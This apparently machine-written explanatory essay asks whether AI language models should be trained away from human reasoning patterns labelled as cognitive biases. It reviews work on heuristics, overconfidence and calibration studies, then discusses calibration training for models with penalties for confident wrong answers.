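# Should AI systems be trained away from human reasoning patterns labelled as biases?

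## What it means to call a pattern of reasoning a bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a norm of good reasoning, such as logic, probability theory or accuracy. Psychologists have proposed a long list of biases since the 1970s. In one of the best-known examples, *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes a man named Steve as shy, tidy and helpful, with a passion for detail. People who judge how likely Steve is to be a librarian or a farmer tend to go by how closely he resembles the stereotype of each, so they favour librarian. But judging by resemblance ignores the fact that farmers greatly outnumber librarians.

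Language models are AI systems that learn to predict text, and developers usually then train them further to follow instructions and earn high ratings. Researchers now test them for the same patterns. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), for example, covers eight well-established cognitive biases in 45 models. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think it would often be a mistake to treat a pattern found this way as a fault and remove it, because a rational reasoner with limited evidence would show several of these patterns.

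Whether a pattern is really an error matters for three practical decisions. A developer may adopt a debiasing objective, a training target that rewards a model for no longer showing the pattern. A tester may build a bias benchmark, a set of test items that scores a model by its distance from a chosen norm. And anyone who builds a model to imitate people, or to learn from their judgments, has to decide whether to filter the pattern out as noise or keep it as part of what those people know. Removing the pattern improves the model if it is a real error, but if it is a sensible response to limited evidence, the same training makes the model worse while improving its benchmark score.

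### Credence and Bayesian updating

Many of the norms in dispute are about credence, the degree of confidence someone has in a claim, from 0 to 1. A person's credence before taking in a piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

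Tversky and Kahneman give the example of an urn of red and white balls, in which two thirds are one colour and one third the other. Each colour is equally likely to be the majority, so the prior odds that red is the majority are 1 to 1. Drawing a red ball is twice as probable if red is the majority (2/3 against 1/3), so each red ball doubles the odds and each white ball halves them. Someone who draws 4 red and 1 white should end with odds of 2⁴/2 = 8 to 1, a credence of about 0.89. Someone who draws 12 red and 8 white should end with 2¹²/2⁸ = 16 to 1, or about 0.94. The second sample is stronger evidence although a smaller share of it is red. Most people feel that the first is much stronger, and the odds they give are far less extreme than the correct ones.

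Steve's case works the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 farmers for each librarian and that the description is five times as likely to fit a librarian as a farmer. The odds that he is a librarian are then 5 to 20, which corresponds to a credence of 0.2.

Bayes' rule specifies how much to revise a belief in response to evidence, but not what to believe beforehand, so two people with different priors can both follow the rule, see the same evidence and still disagree. The rule is also harder to apply when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the evidence makes it rational to be unsure how confident one should be. Some defences of belief polarization depend on the possibility of such evidence.

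### How "bias" became a charge

Tversky and Kahneman studied errors mainly for what they show about how people reason. They proposed that people answer hard questions about probability with heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace the hard question with an easier one. For example, people asked how likely Steve is to be a librarian instead judge how much he is like one. Tversky and Kahneman compared this with eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which usually works because distant things look less sharp. In poor visibility, the same rule makes things seem further away than they are, and this error shows that people are using the rule.

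In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad explains that any single judgment could come from many mental processes, but each heuristic has its own characteristic pattern of departures from the norm. These departures are specific and unexpected enough that finding them in a laboratory is evidence that people used that heuristic.

An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman illustrates the method. They gave people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals. They told some participants that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times higher in the first condition, but the two groups gave almost the same answers. One sketch, of a man named Dick, gave no information about his profession,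 and people put the probability that he was an engineer at 0.5 whichever mix they had been told. Without a sketch, they correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3, so they knew how to use a prior but ignored it once they had a description to compare with a stereotype.

Tversky and Kahneman described the heuristics as highly economical and usually effective, and did not mean their work as a general criticism of human reasoning. As the research grew, though, psychologists began to study biases apart from any heuristic, and "bias" became a criticism that researchers could make without a theory of the underlying process. Thorstad finds the word used in this critical sense on the first page of many papers about language models. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng, for instance, define biases as "flawed human response patterns for decision making under uncertainty". To support such a criticism, a researcher needs both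 an experiment in which behaviour departs from a norm and a reason to think that the norm applied.

### Norms, genuine and otherwise

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines a bias as involving a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. "Systematic" excludes random errors, so a referee whose bad calls fall at random on both teams is incompetent but not biased. "Genuine" excludes departures from a standard that has no authority over the case.

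Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a review of the book, objects to this definition because someone who makes the same mistake in every long division departs systematically from a norm without being biased in any ordinary sense. A more important disagreement concerns misleading evidence. Kelly's account counts truth or accuracy as a norm, so people long ago who believed, on good evidence, that the sun went round the earth seem to qualify as biased. The review replies that the norm for them was to fit their beliefs to the evidence, which they did. Many of the cases that follow depend on the difference between these two norms, because a reasoner can be wrong in a regular, measurable way and still have drawn the right conclusion from the available evidence.

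In statistics "bias" carries no blame. It is the expected gap between a predictor's output and the average value of the quantity it predicts, and a predictor with some bias can beat one with none. Leaving aside noise in the quantity itself:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

A biased thermometer that always reads one degree high has an expected squared error of 1, while an unbiased one whose readings scatter with a standard deviation of three degrees has an expected squared error of 9. Machine learning has a related neutral term, inductive bias, for the assumptions that let a learner generalize beyond the examples it has seen. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) similarly treats bias in general as whatever settles a conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, we interpret shading by assuming that light comes from above, and without some such assumption we could not tell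 a bump from a hollow in a shaded picture. Training could not remove bias in this sense and leave a system that still learns.

Philosophers disagree about how many senses the word "bias" has. Kelly allows a non-pejorative sense, as in a biased coin, but *Comments on Kelly* (Berker, 2025) argues against positing one. The matter is simpler for language models, because people who allege cognitive biases in them mean it as a criticism. In that sense, a pattern of reasoning is a cognitive bias only if it breaks a norm that actually applies to the reasoner, and until that is settled it is an alleged bias.

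### Vindicatory arguments

A vindicatory argument defends an alleged bias as a rational response to the reasoner's situation. Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, develops such arguments. MIT News' *Why rationality can push people in different directions* describes his book in progress, which has chapters on hindsight bias, confirmation bias, overconfidence and polarization. Thorstad sorts the strategies for making vindicatory arguments into four kinds.

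**Availability bias is badly defined.** People are said to show it when they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. "Easily" can mean that recall feels effortless, or that a person retrieves many examples quickly. Quick recall of many examples is some evidence that the thing is common, so relying on it is not an error in itself, and a critic who calls it a bias has to show that the person misused that evidence.

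**The norm is wrong.** Suppose a psychologist held that people who know nothing about a stranger should always give even odds that the stranger is an engineer or a lawyer. The participants who answered 0.7 when they had no sketch would then look biased, even though they were right and the psychologist's standard was wrong.

An answer that looks biased may instead show that the participant read the task differently. In the argument "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk," the conclusion follows from the premises but is false. Someone who rejects the argument may have made a logical error, or may have answered the different, more usual question of whether the argument gives a reason to believe its conclusion.

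**The pattern works well in its usual environment.** The assumption that light comes from above misleads people looking at certain printed pictures but helps them nearly everywhere else. Tversky and Kahneman would agree with much of this, since they wrote that heuristics are useful. People still disagree about whether good overall results excuse the individual errors, and that depends on whether they are assessing the method or a single answer.

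Resource-rationality gives a more exact version of the case for assessing the method. Lieder (2020) defines human rationality as the use of cognitive strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources, chiefly time and computation. In simplified form, the rational strategy is the one with the highest value of

expected benefit of the answer − cost of reaching it

Thorstad's example of anchoring shows how a good strategy can produce a skewed answer. Someone estimating the year George Washington first became president might start from 1776, a date most Americans know, and adjust upwards. People typically stop at around 1786.5, and the right answer is 1789. The estimate is skewed towards the starting point, but more thinking could improve it by at most two and a half years, which for most purposes is not worth much effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational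 analysis*, claim that models that weigh accuracy against effort can reconcile people's most impressive cognitive skills with their apparent irrationality.

The defence holds only for a reasoner that would need significant time or effort to think longer, so if thinking longer becomes easy, the same answer is no longer excusable.

### The Panglossian objection

Human reasoning can be defended in so many ways that an advocate could excuse nearly any mistake. Kahneman complained in 1981 that the defenders of human rationality recognised only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, called such defenders Panglossians, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that we live in the best of all possible worlds. Stanovich and West also found it suspicious that Panglossians reject norms that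 most people violate but never seem to find fault with norms that most people satisfy.

Stanovich and West tested rival explanations of reasoning errors by looking at differences between people. If errors were passing lapses of attention, a person's errors on one task should not predict their errors on another. In the experiments they often did, and Stanovich and West concluded that lapses explain little. Limits on mental capacity explained more on several tasks. When abler and more reflective people favour the textbook answer, this gives some support to the textbook norm, though they may just have been taught it. If ability makes no difference, the norm or the interpretation of the task is worth re-examining.

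Thorstad rejects the Panglossian label and accepts that even if some patterns are successfully defended, the others still have to be examined one at a time. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a summary of the project for Vanderbilt University, Thorstad (2024) accepted that there is good evidence of framing effects in language models, where a change of wording alone changes the choice, and judged those effects undesirable. A defence of a pattern is also more convincing when it makes a prediction that could fail. For example, if people give the "wrong" answer because they read the task differently, clearer wording should change their answer.

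### From people to language models

All of these norms were developed for people, and many philosophers doubt that any norms of reasoning apply to language models, because the models may lack consciousness, unified agency or real understanding. Thorstad avoids this problem with what he calls a surrogate account, on which a model shows a cognitive bias if a person who behaved the same way would show one. He gives the example of a list of 19 famous actresses and 20 less famous male actors. People who see the list tend to recall it as containing more women. If that is a bias in people, a model that gives the same answer after seeing the list has the bias too. Readers who think that models only simulate reasoning can apply the test to the outputs alone.

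Models might also be subject to norms very different from ours. Thorstad answers that, if so, there would be little reason to look for human biases in them. This is a fair reply to researchers who base their allegations of bias on a comparison with people. It is less helpful to a developer, who has to decide what to do with the model whether or not the comparison was a good idea.

A model can match human behaviour in a different situation, which weakens the comparison. Johnson makes a similar point about software that predicts reoffending, which may give a person the same risk rating as a human judge would without necessarily using the same kind of reasoning. In the case of the actors, a person has to rely on memory, and famous names are easier to remember. A model usually has the whole list in its prompt and could count the names, so limited recall doesn't excuse its answer, even if it excuses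 the person's.

Differences in evidence can instead make a pattern of reasoning more justified in a model than in a person. A person given an odd question in a laboratory knows that psychologists ask trick questions, while a model trained mostly on honest requests has good reason to take the question at face value. Purposes differ too. A rough guess may be enough for a busy person, but the same guess from a model may go straight into a medical or financial decision by someone who would gladly have waited for a careful answer.

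Following an observation by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues, Thorstad also argues that the resemblance between people and language models is itself evidence that the shared pattern is rational. If two very different kinds of reasoner arrive at the same pattern, it is more likely that both are responding to the same rational pressure than that both are making the same mistake. This would be strong evidence if the two were independent, but language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up the mistake from us.

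## Overconfidence in people: a quiz about city populations

Psychologists usually look for overconfidence with a calibration study. They ask people a series of questions with two possible answers, such as whether Denver or Phoenix has the larger population. Each person picks an answer and says how confident they are, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. The researchers group the answers by confidence and count how many in each group are right. A person is calibrated at 80% if 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right.

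People are often right less frequently than their stated confidence implies. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) reports that people are typically right about 80% of the time when they say they are 100% confident, and about 75% when they say 90%. Many psychologists have concluded that people are irrationally overconfident, and some have blamed overconfidence for market crashes and wars. Kahneman said overconfidence was what he would eliminate if he had a magic wand.

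In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) accepts the measurements but questions whether they show overconfidence. He calls people over-calibrated when their confidence is higher than the share of their claims that are true, which can be checked by counting. People are overconfident when they are more confident than their evidence warrants, and counting correct answers does not show that directly.

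### From wrong to irrational

Dorst imagines a test-taker called Calvin and considers all the answers that Calvin is 80% confident in. Calvin's confidence in them is C = 0.8, the share that are true is T, and the average confidence that his evidence warrants is R. He is over-calibrated if T is below C, and overconfident if R is below C. A calibration study measures C and T, so it is evidence of overconfidence only if T is a good guide to R. Dorst knows of no study that investigates R as a separate quantity.

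If Calvin is 80% confident in each of many claims, he must expect 80% of them to be true to be consistent with probability theory. This requirement applies only to his own expectations. A researcher who knows things that Calvin doesn't may have good reason to expect a different percentage.

A rational person can be badly calibrated. A student whose teacher gave her an outdated geography textbook will get many answers wrong even if she reasons well. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time should be 60% confident of heads on each of 100 tosses, and has made no mistake if only 30 land heads. Miscalibration is even certain in some cases. If someone is about to draw a coin at random from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and toss it ten times, a rational person will be 60% confident of heads on each toss, but all ten tosses will land the same way.

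### Bianca and the coins

Dorst uses a story about coins to explain when the step from T to R is sound. Long ago, someone tossed a large collection of biased coins and recorded each toss on a stone tablet, with a drawing of the coin's markings on one side and the result on the other. The markings reveal the coin's bias. Nobody can read them any more, but a woman called Bianca claims she can. To test her, we draw tablets at random, show her the markings, and ask her to guess the result and say how confident she is. If 79% of her 80%-confident guesses are right, we have good evidence that she can read the coins, but if only 60% are, we have evidence that she can't.

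This is a good test because anyone who knows that a coin has an 80% bias towards heads should be 80% confident that it landed heads, and because, once we know the biases, learning how some coins landed gives us no more information about the others. In Calvin's case, the rational confidence in an answer takes the place of the coin's bias, and Dorst states a matching condition for each of these facts.

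*Deference* requires the researcher to trust the confidence that is rational for Calvin. If g is any one of his 80% answers, then

P(g is true, given that R = x) = x

*Independence* requires that, given R, learning whether some of Calvin's answers were right does not change the probability that the others are right.

When both conditions hold, the researcher should expect T to be close to R, so a calibration score is evidence about rationality. Deference fails in the outdated textbook example because the researcher knows that the student's evidence is misleading and the student doesn't. Independence fails in the urn example because if one toss lands heads, they all will.

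Dorst gives an example with numbers. Calvin has 50 answers at 80% confidence, and the researcher starts out thinking that every whole percentage from 60% to 99% is equally likely to be R. Calvin counts as substantially overconfident if R is below 75%. That covers 15 of the 40 values, so the starting probability is 37.5%. The researcher then learns that 35 of the 50 answers, or 70%, are true. If R = t, the probability of that result is proportional to

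t³⁵ × (1 − t)¹⁵

which is highest at t = 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Calvin is substantially overconfident rises to 78%.

Suppose the researcher also learns something about the test that lowers deference by 10 points, so that an answer in which Calvin should be 80% confident has only a 70% chance of being true. His score of 35 out of 50, which earlier counted against him, now counts in his favour, because it is what the researcher should expect if he is rational. The probability that he is substantially overconfident falls from 37.5% to 22%, and the probability that R is between 75% and 85% rises from 27.5% to 61%.

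Philosophers also dispute Deference. If the same evidence permits several levels of confidence, a cautious researcher need not adopt the level that is rational for Calvin. Deference must also sometimes fail if evidence can be ambiguous. Dorst leaves open whether calibration studies can support any conclusion about rationality if either view is right.

### The hard-easy effect

Researchers almost always learn the hit rate, the share of all answers on the test that are correct, and this can lower deference. Dorst argues that a low hit rate is not itself evidence of overconfidence, because the hit rate depends on which answers Calvin picks, not on how sure he is of them. If his evidence warrants 70% confidence in Phoenix and he is 90% confident, he still picks Phoenix, as he would if he were rational. But a low hit rate does affect how far the researcher should trust his answers. A researcher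 who knows that every answer was wrong should have no confidence in any of them, however reasonable it was for Calvin to be 80% confident.

One of the main findings of calibration research is that people tend to be overconfident on hard tests, where they answer fewer than 75% of questions correctly, and underconfident on easier ones. This is called the hard-easy effect. A common explanation is that people don't adjust their confidence enough for the difficulty of the task.

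To find out how a perfect reasoner would do, Dorst simulated Bianca taking many thousands of tests. The program picked coins at random with biases between 50% and 100%, and Bianca knew every bias exactly. She was perfectly calibrated over all the tests, but she showed the hard-easy effect without making any errors of reasoning. Her average confidence was 72.7% on tests where only 60% of her guesses were right, and only 77% on tests where 90% were right.

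A test can have a low hit rate because it includes many coins with weak biases, or because an unusual number of coins landed against their bias. Bianca can see the weak biases and lowers her confidence to match, but she can't predict bad luck. Researchers who select tests with low hit rates therefore tend to select ones where she was unlucky.

The excuse applies only if the test-taker had no reason to expect a hard test. Someone who has seen their poor results on ten similar tests should expect to do badly on the next one, and has no such excuse for being as confident as before.

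### The study of American cities

Dorst tried the method on real people. He made all 190 possible pairs from the 20 most populous US cities, recruited 200 US residents online, and asked each which city was larger in 20 random pairs. He then divided the questions into hard ones, where fewer than 75% of answers were correct, and easy ones.

| Questions | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
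| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |

The hard-easy effect is large here. People did worse than chance on the hard questions, so what they knew about those cities was probably misleading.

Dorst compared these results with simulated tests that had similar hit rates. A perfect Bianca was also far from calibrated on them, so part of the gap between confidence and accuracy is not a sign of irrationality. But real people did clearly worse. Their accuracy rose with their confidence, but less than hers did. If the simulation is a fair model of the test, they fell well short of perfect rationality.

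A second simulation came much closer to the data. In it, Bianca's stated confidence is the correct figure plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Dorst chose the typical size of the error to fit the results. The best fit was a standard deviation of 0.3, the largest value he tried, on a scale that runs only from 0.5 to 1. People like this would be rational on average but often far off on a particular question. They would also be overconfident, in Dorst's sense, about the answers they were surest of, because stated confidence is more likely to reach the top of the scale when the error is upwards.

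Both simulations also had trouble producing a test as hard as the real one. Of 8 million simulated tests with random error, only 183 had a hit rate of 51.5% or less, while people got 45.2% of the hard questions right. Dorst thinks this is because Independence fails. All the questions are about cities, so someone with misleading evidence about one pair probably has misleading evidence about others. He built a third model in which the evidence varies in how misleading it is, and it fitted well with half as much random error. But he decided to apply this model only after seeing the results, and he warns readers to be very cautious about it.

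The study makes a better case against the usual test of overconfidence than for human rationality. Perfect calibration is the wrong standard, but the better standard still leaves some errors unexplained. The models that explain those errors best also have the most freedom to fit the data.

### Which questions get asked

Dorst's argument adds to an older debate about how researchers choose their questions. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) proposed that people judge the size of a city from cues, such as whether it is a state capital or has a well-known soccer team. People learn from experience roughly how reliable each cue is, so their confidence should be about right for an ordinary sample of cities. But quiz writers like tricky questions, where the cues fail. For example, most people wrongly think that New York is further north than Rome.

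The researchers tested this on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. On 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, the students were 66.7% confident on average and got 52.9% right. They also answered questions about 300 pairs of cities drawn from a random sample of large West German cities. On these they were 70.8% confident and got 71.7% right, so the overconfidence had disappeared. It came back in a subset of the city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones.

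Other psychologists objected that the random sample was too easy to reveal overconfidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, answered that the hard-easy effect is largely a product of how researchers measure it. They describe four groups of people whose true accuracy and confidence are both 75%. By luck, two groups score 80% on a test and two score 70%. The lucky groups look underconfident by 5 points and the unlucky ones overconfident by 5, which produces a perfect hard-easy effect even though everyone's confidence matches their true accuracy.

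The ends of the confidence scale cause a similar problem. Someone who is certain of an answer can't report more than 100%, so any error in reporting has to be downwards, and for someone who is guessing, at 50%, it has to be upwards. Juslin and his colleagues reviewed the studies that used general-knowledge questions with two answers, and found that correcting for these two problems almost eliminated the hard-easy effect. They found very little support for a bias in people's thinking, and difficulty alone did not account for the difference between random and hand-picked questions. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived mathematically that all types of judges show the effect in almost all cases. If so, we learn little from finding it about whether a particular judge reasons well.

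### Comparisons with other people

The word "overconfidence" also covers three errors that *The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates: overestimating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high compared with others, and being too sure that one knows the truth. The first two don't follow the pattern that simple vanity would produce. On hard tasks, people overestimate how well they did but wrongly believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their performance but wrongly believe that they did better than others.

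Moore and Healy argue that people can overestimate their own scores and still think they are below average because they are unsure how hard a task is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone expects to score 50 on a quiz that turns out to be hard, and the true average is 20. Someone who scores 20 notices that she did badly and guesses that she scored 30. She knows less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to 50, at perhaps 40. She has overestimated her own score but still thinks she is below average. Grieco and Hogarth later tested this account in four experiments. It correctly predicted people's estimates of their own performance, but the results for rankings were mixed. People were not overconfident about their rank, and in one set-up they were extremely underconfident.

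Most people rate themselves above average on easy tasks. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argue that perfectly rational people could do the same. Suppose that half of all drivers are good and never have accidents, while the other half have a 40% chance of an accident each year. After a year, 80% of drivers have had no accident. Each of them should be 62.5% (50/80) confident of being a good driver, so 80% of drivers can rationally believe that they are probably in the better half.

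This criticism does not explain all overconfidence. In *Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?*, Benoit, Dubra and Moore (2015) designed a stricter test that takes such reasoning into account and used it in two experiments with easy quizzes. People still ranked themselves higher than a rational population would if it cared only about money.

### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

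Gigerenzer also objected, more radically, that a gap between confidence and accuracy breaks no rule of probability. On the frequentist view, probabilities are long-run frequencies, so a single answer has no probability. On the main rival view, probabilities are personal degrees of belief, which must be consistent with each other but which no experience can prove wrong.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that participants in most of these experiments were told to match their stated confidence to their expected accuracy. Those who failed to do so were either too optimistic or misusing the scale, and both are errors. They gave the example of a patient whose surgeon is 99% confident that he will recover completely, and who would have good reason to be upset on learning that such predictions come true only 75% of the time. They also pointed out that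 choosing questions at random does not always remove the effect. Some studies with slightly harder random questions found substantial overconfidence, and so did studies of real predictions about recessions, medical diagnoses and bridge tournaments, where nobody had picked tricky items.

Kahneman and Tversky write, "We believe that subjective probability judgments should be calibrated". Their standard is accuracy, while Dorst's is fit with the evidence. The patient needs accuracy, and it makes little difference to him whether the surgeon's mistake was reasonable. Dorst's defence is also weak in this case, because a surgeon can find out how earlier patients did. If she has that record and stays 99% confident, she is ignoring evidence.

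One of Gigerenzer's own findings is harder to excuse. He and his colleagues asked the Konstanz students how many of the 50 general-knowledge questions they thought they had got right. Their estimates averaged 52%, very close to their actual score, although their average confidence in the individual answers was 67%. Gigerenzer took this to show that people, like statisticians, distinguish between single events and frequencies. But if the students' percentages were credences, their beliefs were inconsistent, because your average credence in a set of answers must equal the share you expect to be right. Bad luck and misleading questions can't explain that inconsistency. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge each case by its own details and neglect what they know about similar cases. The only way to defend the students is to deny that the percentages were credences, and a similar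 defence has become important for another type of test.

### Interval estimates and incentives

Researchers can also ask for a range that a person is 90% confident contains some number, such as the population of the United Kingdom. These ranges typically contain the true value only 40% to 60% of the time. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* reports experiments in which some ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been given what people knew, while questions with two possible answers produced much less overconfidence. Many researchers therefore regard ranges as the best evidence that people are overconfident.

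Dorst's first reply is that a 90% range combines the opinion that the number is not below the range with the opinion that it is not above it, each held with 95% confidence. His simulations suggest that on a hard test, at most 75% of the opinions that even a rational person holds with 95% confidence will be true. Each of the two opinions would then be false at least 25% of the time, and they can't both be false at once, so the range would miss the number at least 50% of the time.

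The other reply, which Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern make in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, is that people asked for a 90% range give a guess instead, and a guess has to be informative as well as accurate. A dinner guest who says "5:30ish" is more helpful than one who says "between 5 and 8", although the second is more likely to be right. By the estimates Dorst and Mandelkern cite, people would have to make their ranges 5 to 17 times wider to be right 90% of the time.

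Several odd findings support this. People give ranges of about the same width whether researchers ask for 50%, 90% or 99% confidence. When researchers in one study asked people how many of their own ten 90% ranges contained the true value, the average answer was 6. In another study, people's 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave the range directly, and 57% of the time when they gave the lower and upper limits in answer to separate questions. The theory predicts this improvement, because a narrower range is more informative but a lower limit is no more informative for being higher. It doesn't explain why the better result was still 23 points short of 80%.

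A commenter on the post objected that this does not make the behaviour rational. If people understand what a 90% range is, can give one and earn money for being calibrated, then giving a narrower range is a mistake. Dorst replied that most studies don't reward people in a way that makes honest ranges their best strategy. People paid for accuracy should give enormous ranges, and people paid for getting exactly nine ranges out of ten correct should give nine from zero to infinity and one that is absurdly wrong. The commenter suggested also holding people to the narrower ranges that their answers imply, which would make such tricks harder. Dorst agreed that some such method should work, and that people who still gave ranges that were too narrow would be irrational at least in that situation. He added that a habit of giving informative guesses might still be worthwhile overall, if changing it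 for every unusual task takes too much effort.

*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* avoids the problem by not asking for ranges. The researchers made it worse to miss in one direction than in the other, and measured how far people moved their estimates towards the safer side. Someone who is unsure of a number should move a long way. People moved less than they should have given what they knew, so they acted as if they knew more than they did. A wish to be informative can't easily explain this, so it is stronger evidence of real overconfidence than the narrow ranges are.

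### What calibration scores are good for

Dorst still considers calibration scores useful, calling them "a great guide to how wrong your past judgments were", and therefore to how to do better in future. If Calvin learns that only 60% of the answers he was 80% confident in were true, he has evidence that he lacked when he took the test. He should be less confident about similar questions next time, even if his earlier confidence was reasonable. Likewise, developers who train language models to state calibrated confidence can use the scores to correct a model without first deciding whether its confidence was irrational.

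## Training language models to state calibrated confidence

Calibration training is the clearest existing example of training a model to remove a bias. A developer asks a model many questions with known answers, compares the confidence it states with the share it gets right, and rewards it for closing the gap. If people's overconfidence is often a reasonable response to misleading evidence, as Dorst argues, developers might have a reason not to train it out of models. Whether they have such a reason depends on what causes a model's overconfidence and what the training rewards.

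### Where a model's overconfidence comes from

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this stage favours calibration. Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to text that occurs in its training data. If a model gave too much probability to some class of statements, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct the error. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after further training.

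A calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it can be perfectly calibrated by assigning equal probability to all 365 days, but any date it gives will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appeared only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, unless it learns to answer "I don't know".

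Developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds that earn a high reward. When a program can check the answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under this rule, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better policy. Most tests score answers the same way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including a set of very hard expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

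A model's overconfidence need not come from human reasoning. Models may learn some of it from human text or from raters who prefer confident answers, but a reward for guessing could produce it even in a model that had never seen an overconfident sentence.

### Penalising wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

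t / (1 − t)

points. A model whose credence in its answer is p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Answering at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. Answering at 80% has an expected score of 0.2, so it is worth doing. Right-or-wrong grading would give these two answers expected scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and a model that wanted a high mark would give both.

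Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties, including older versions of the American SAT. The proposal is unusual in stating the threshold in the question. If testers don't disclose the penalty, a cautious model does best on some tests and a bold one on others, and only a model that is always right can be best on all of them. Stating it makes one policy best on every test, which is to answer only when confidence is above the threshold. Testers can then vary the threshold, t, and check whether the model's errors fall as they should.

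### Rewarding an accurate number

A threshold reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below t. To train the stated number itself, researchers use a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

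The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is lowest when q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90%, and 0.40 for stating 100%. It is also 0.33 for stating 30%, so the penalty for underconfidence is the same as for overconfidence of the same size.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. If a calibrated model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so it always does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Under some other scoring rules, a model could do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong, with 0% confidence, to avoid any penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, a model that is 50% sure of its best answer has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 =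 −0.19, whereas the wrong answer would get 0.

The researchers applied their method to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had incomplete evidence. They then tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets, covering subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A score of 0 is perfect.

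| Training | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same reward minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correct answers was wrong on 37% of familiar questions, with a calibration error of 0.37, and on 46% of questions in the other sets, with a calibration error of 0.46. Giving every answer 100% confidence would produce exactly these calibration errors. The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

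The error of 0.53 before any reinforcement learning does not contradict Kalai and colleagues, whose argument concerns the probabilities that a model gives to pieces of text. Damani and colleagues measured the percentages that a model writes when asked how sure it is, and pretraining does little to make those accurate. Later work has kept the same basic reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness, but has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

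### Comparing models with people

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a measure from psychology to models, subtracting the share of answers that are right from average confidence. It reports that the size of this gap depended on the question set, and that models tended to round their confidence to the nearest 5%, much as people do. The gap also grew as questions got harder, which resembles the hard-easy effect. In people, part of that effect arises because researchers pick out the questions that people happened to get wrong. In this study, the researchers set the difficulty in advance by deciding how close an estimate had to be to count as right, so chance errors are a less likely explanation.

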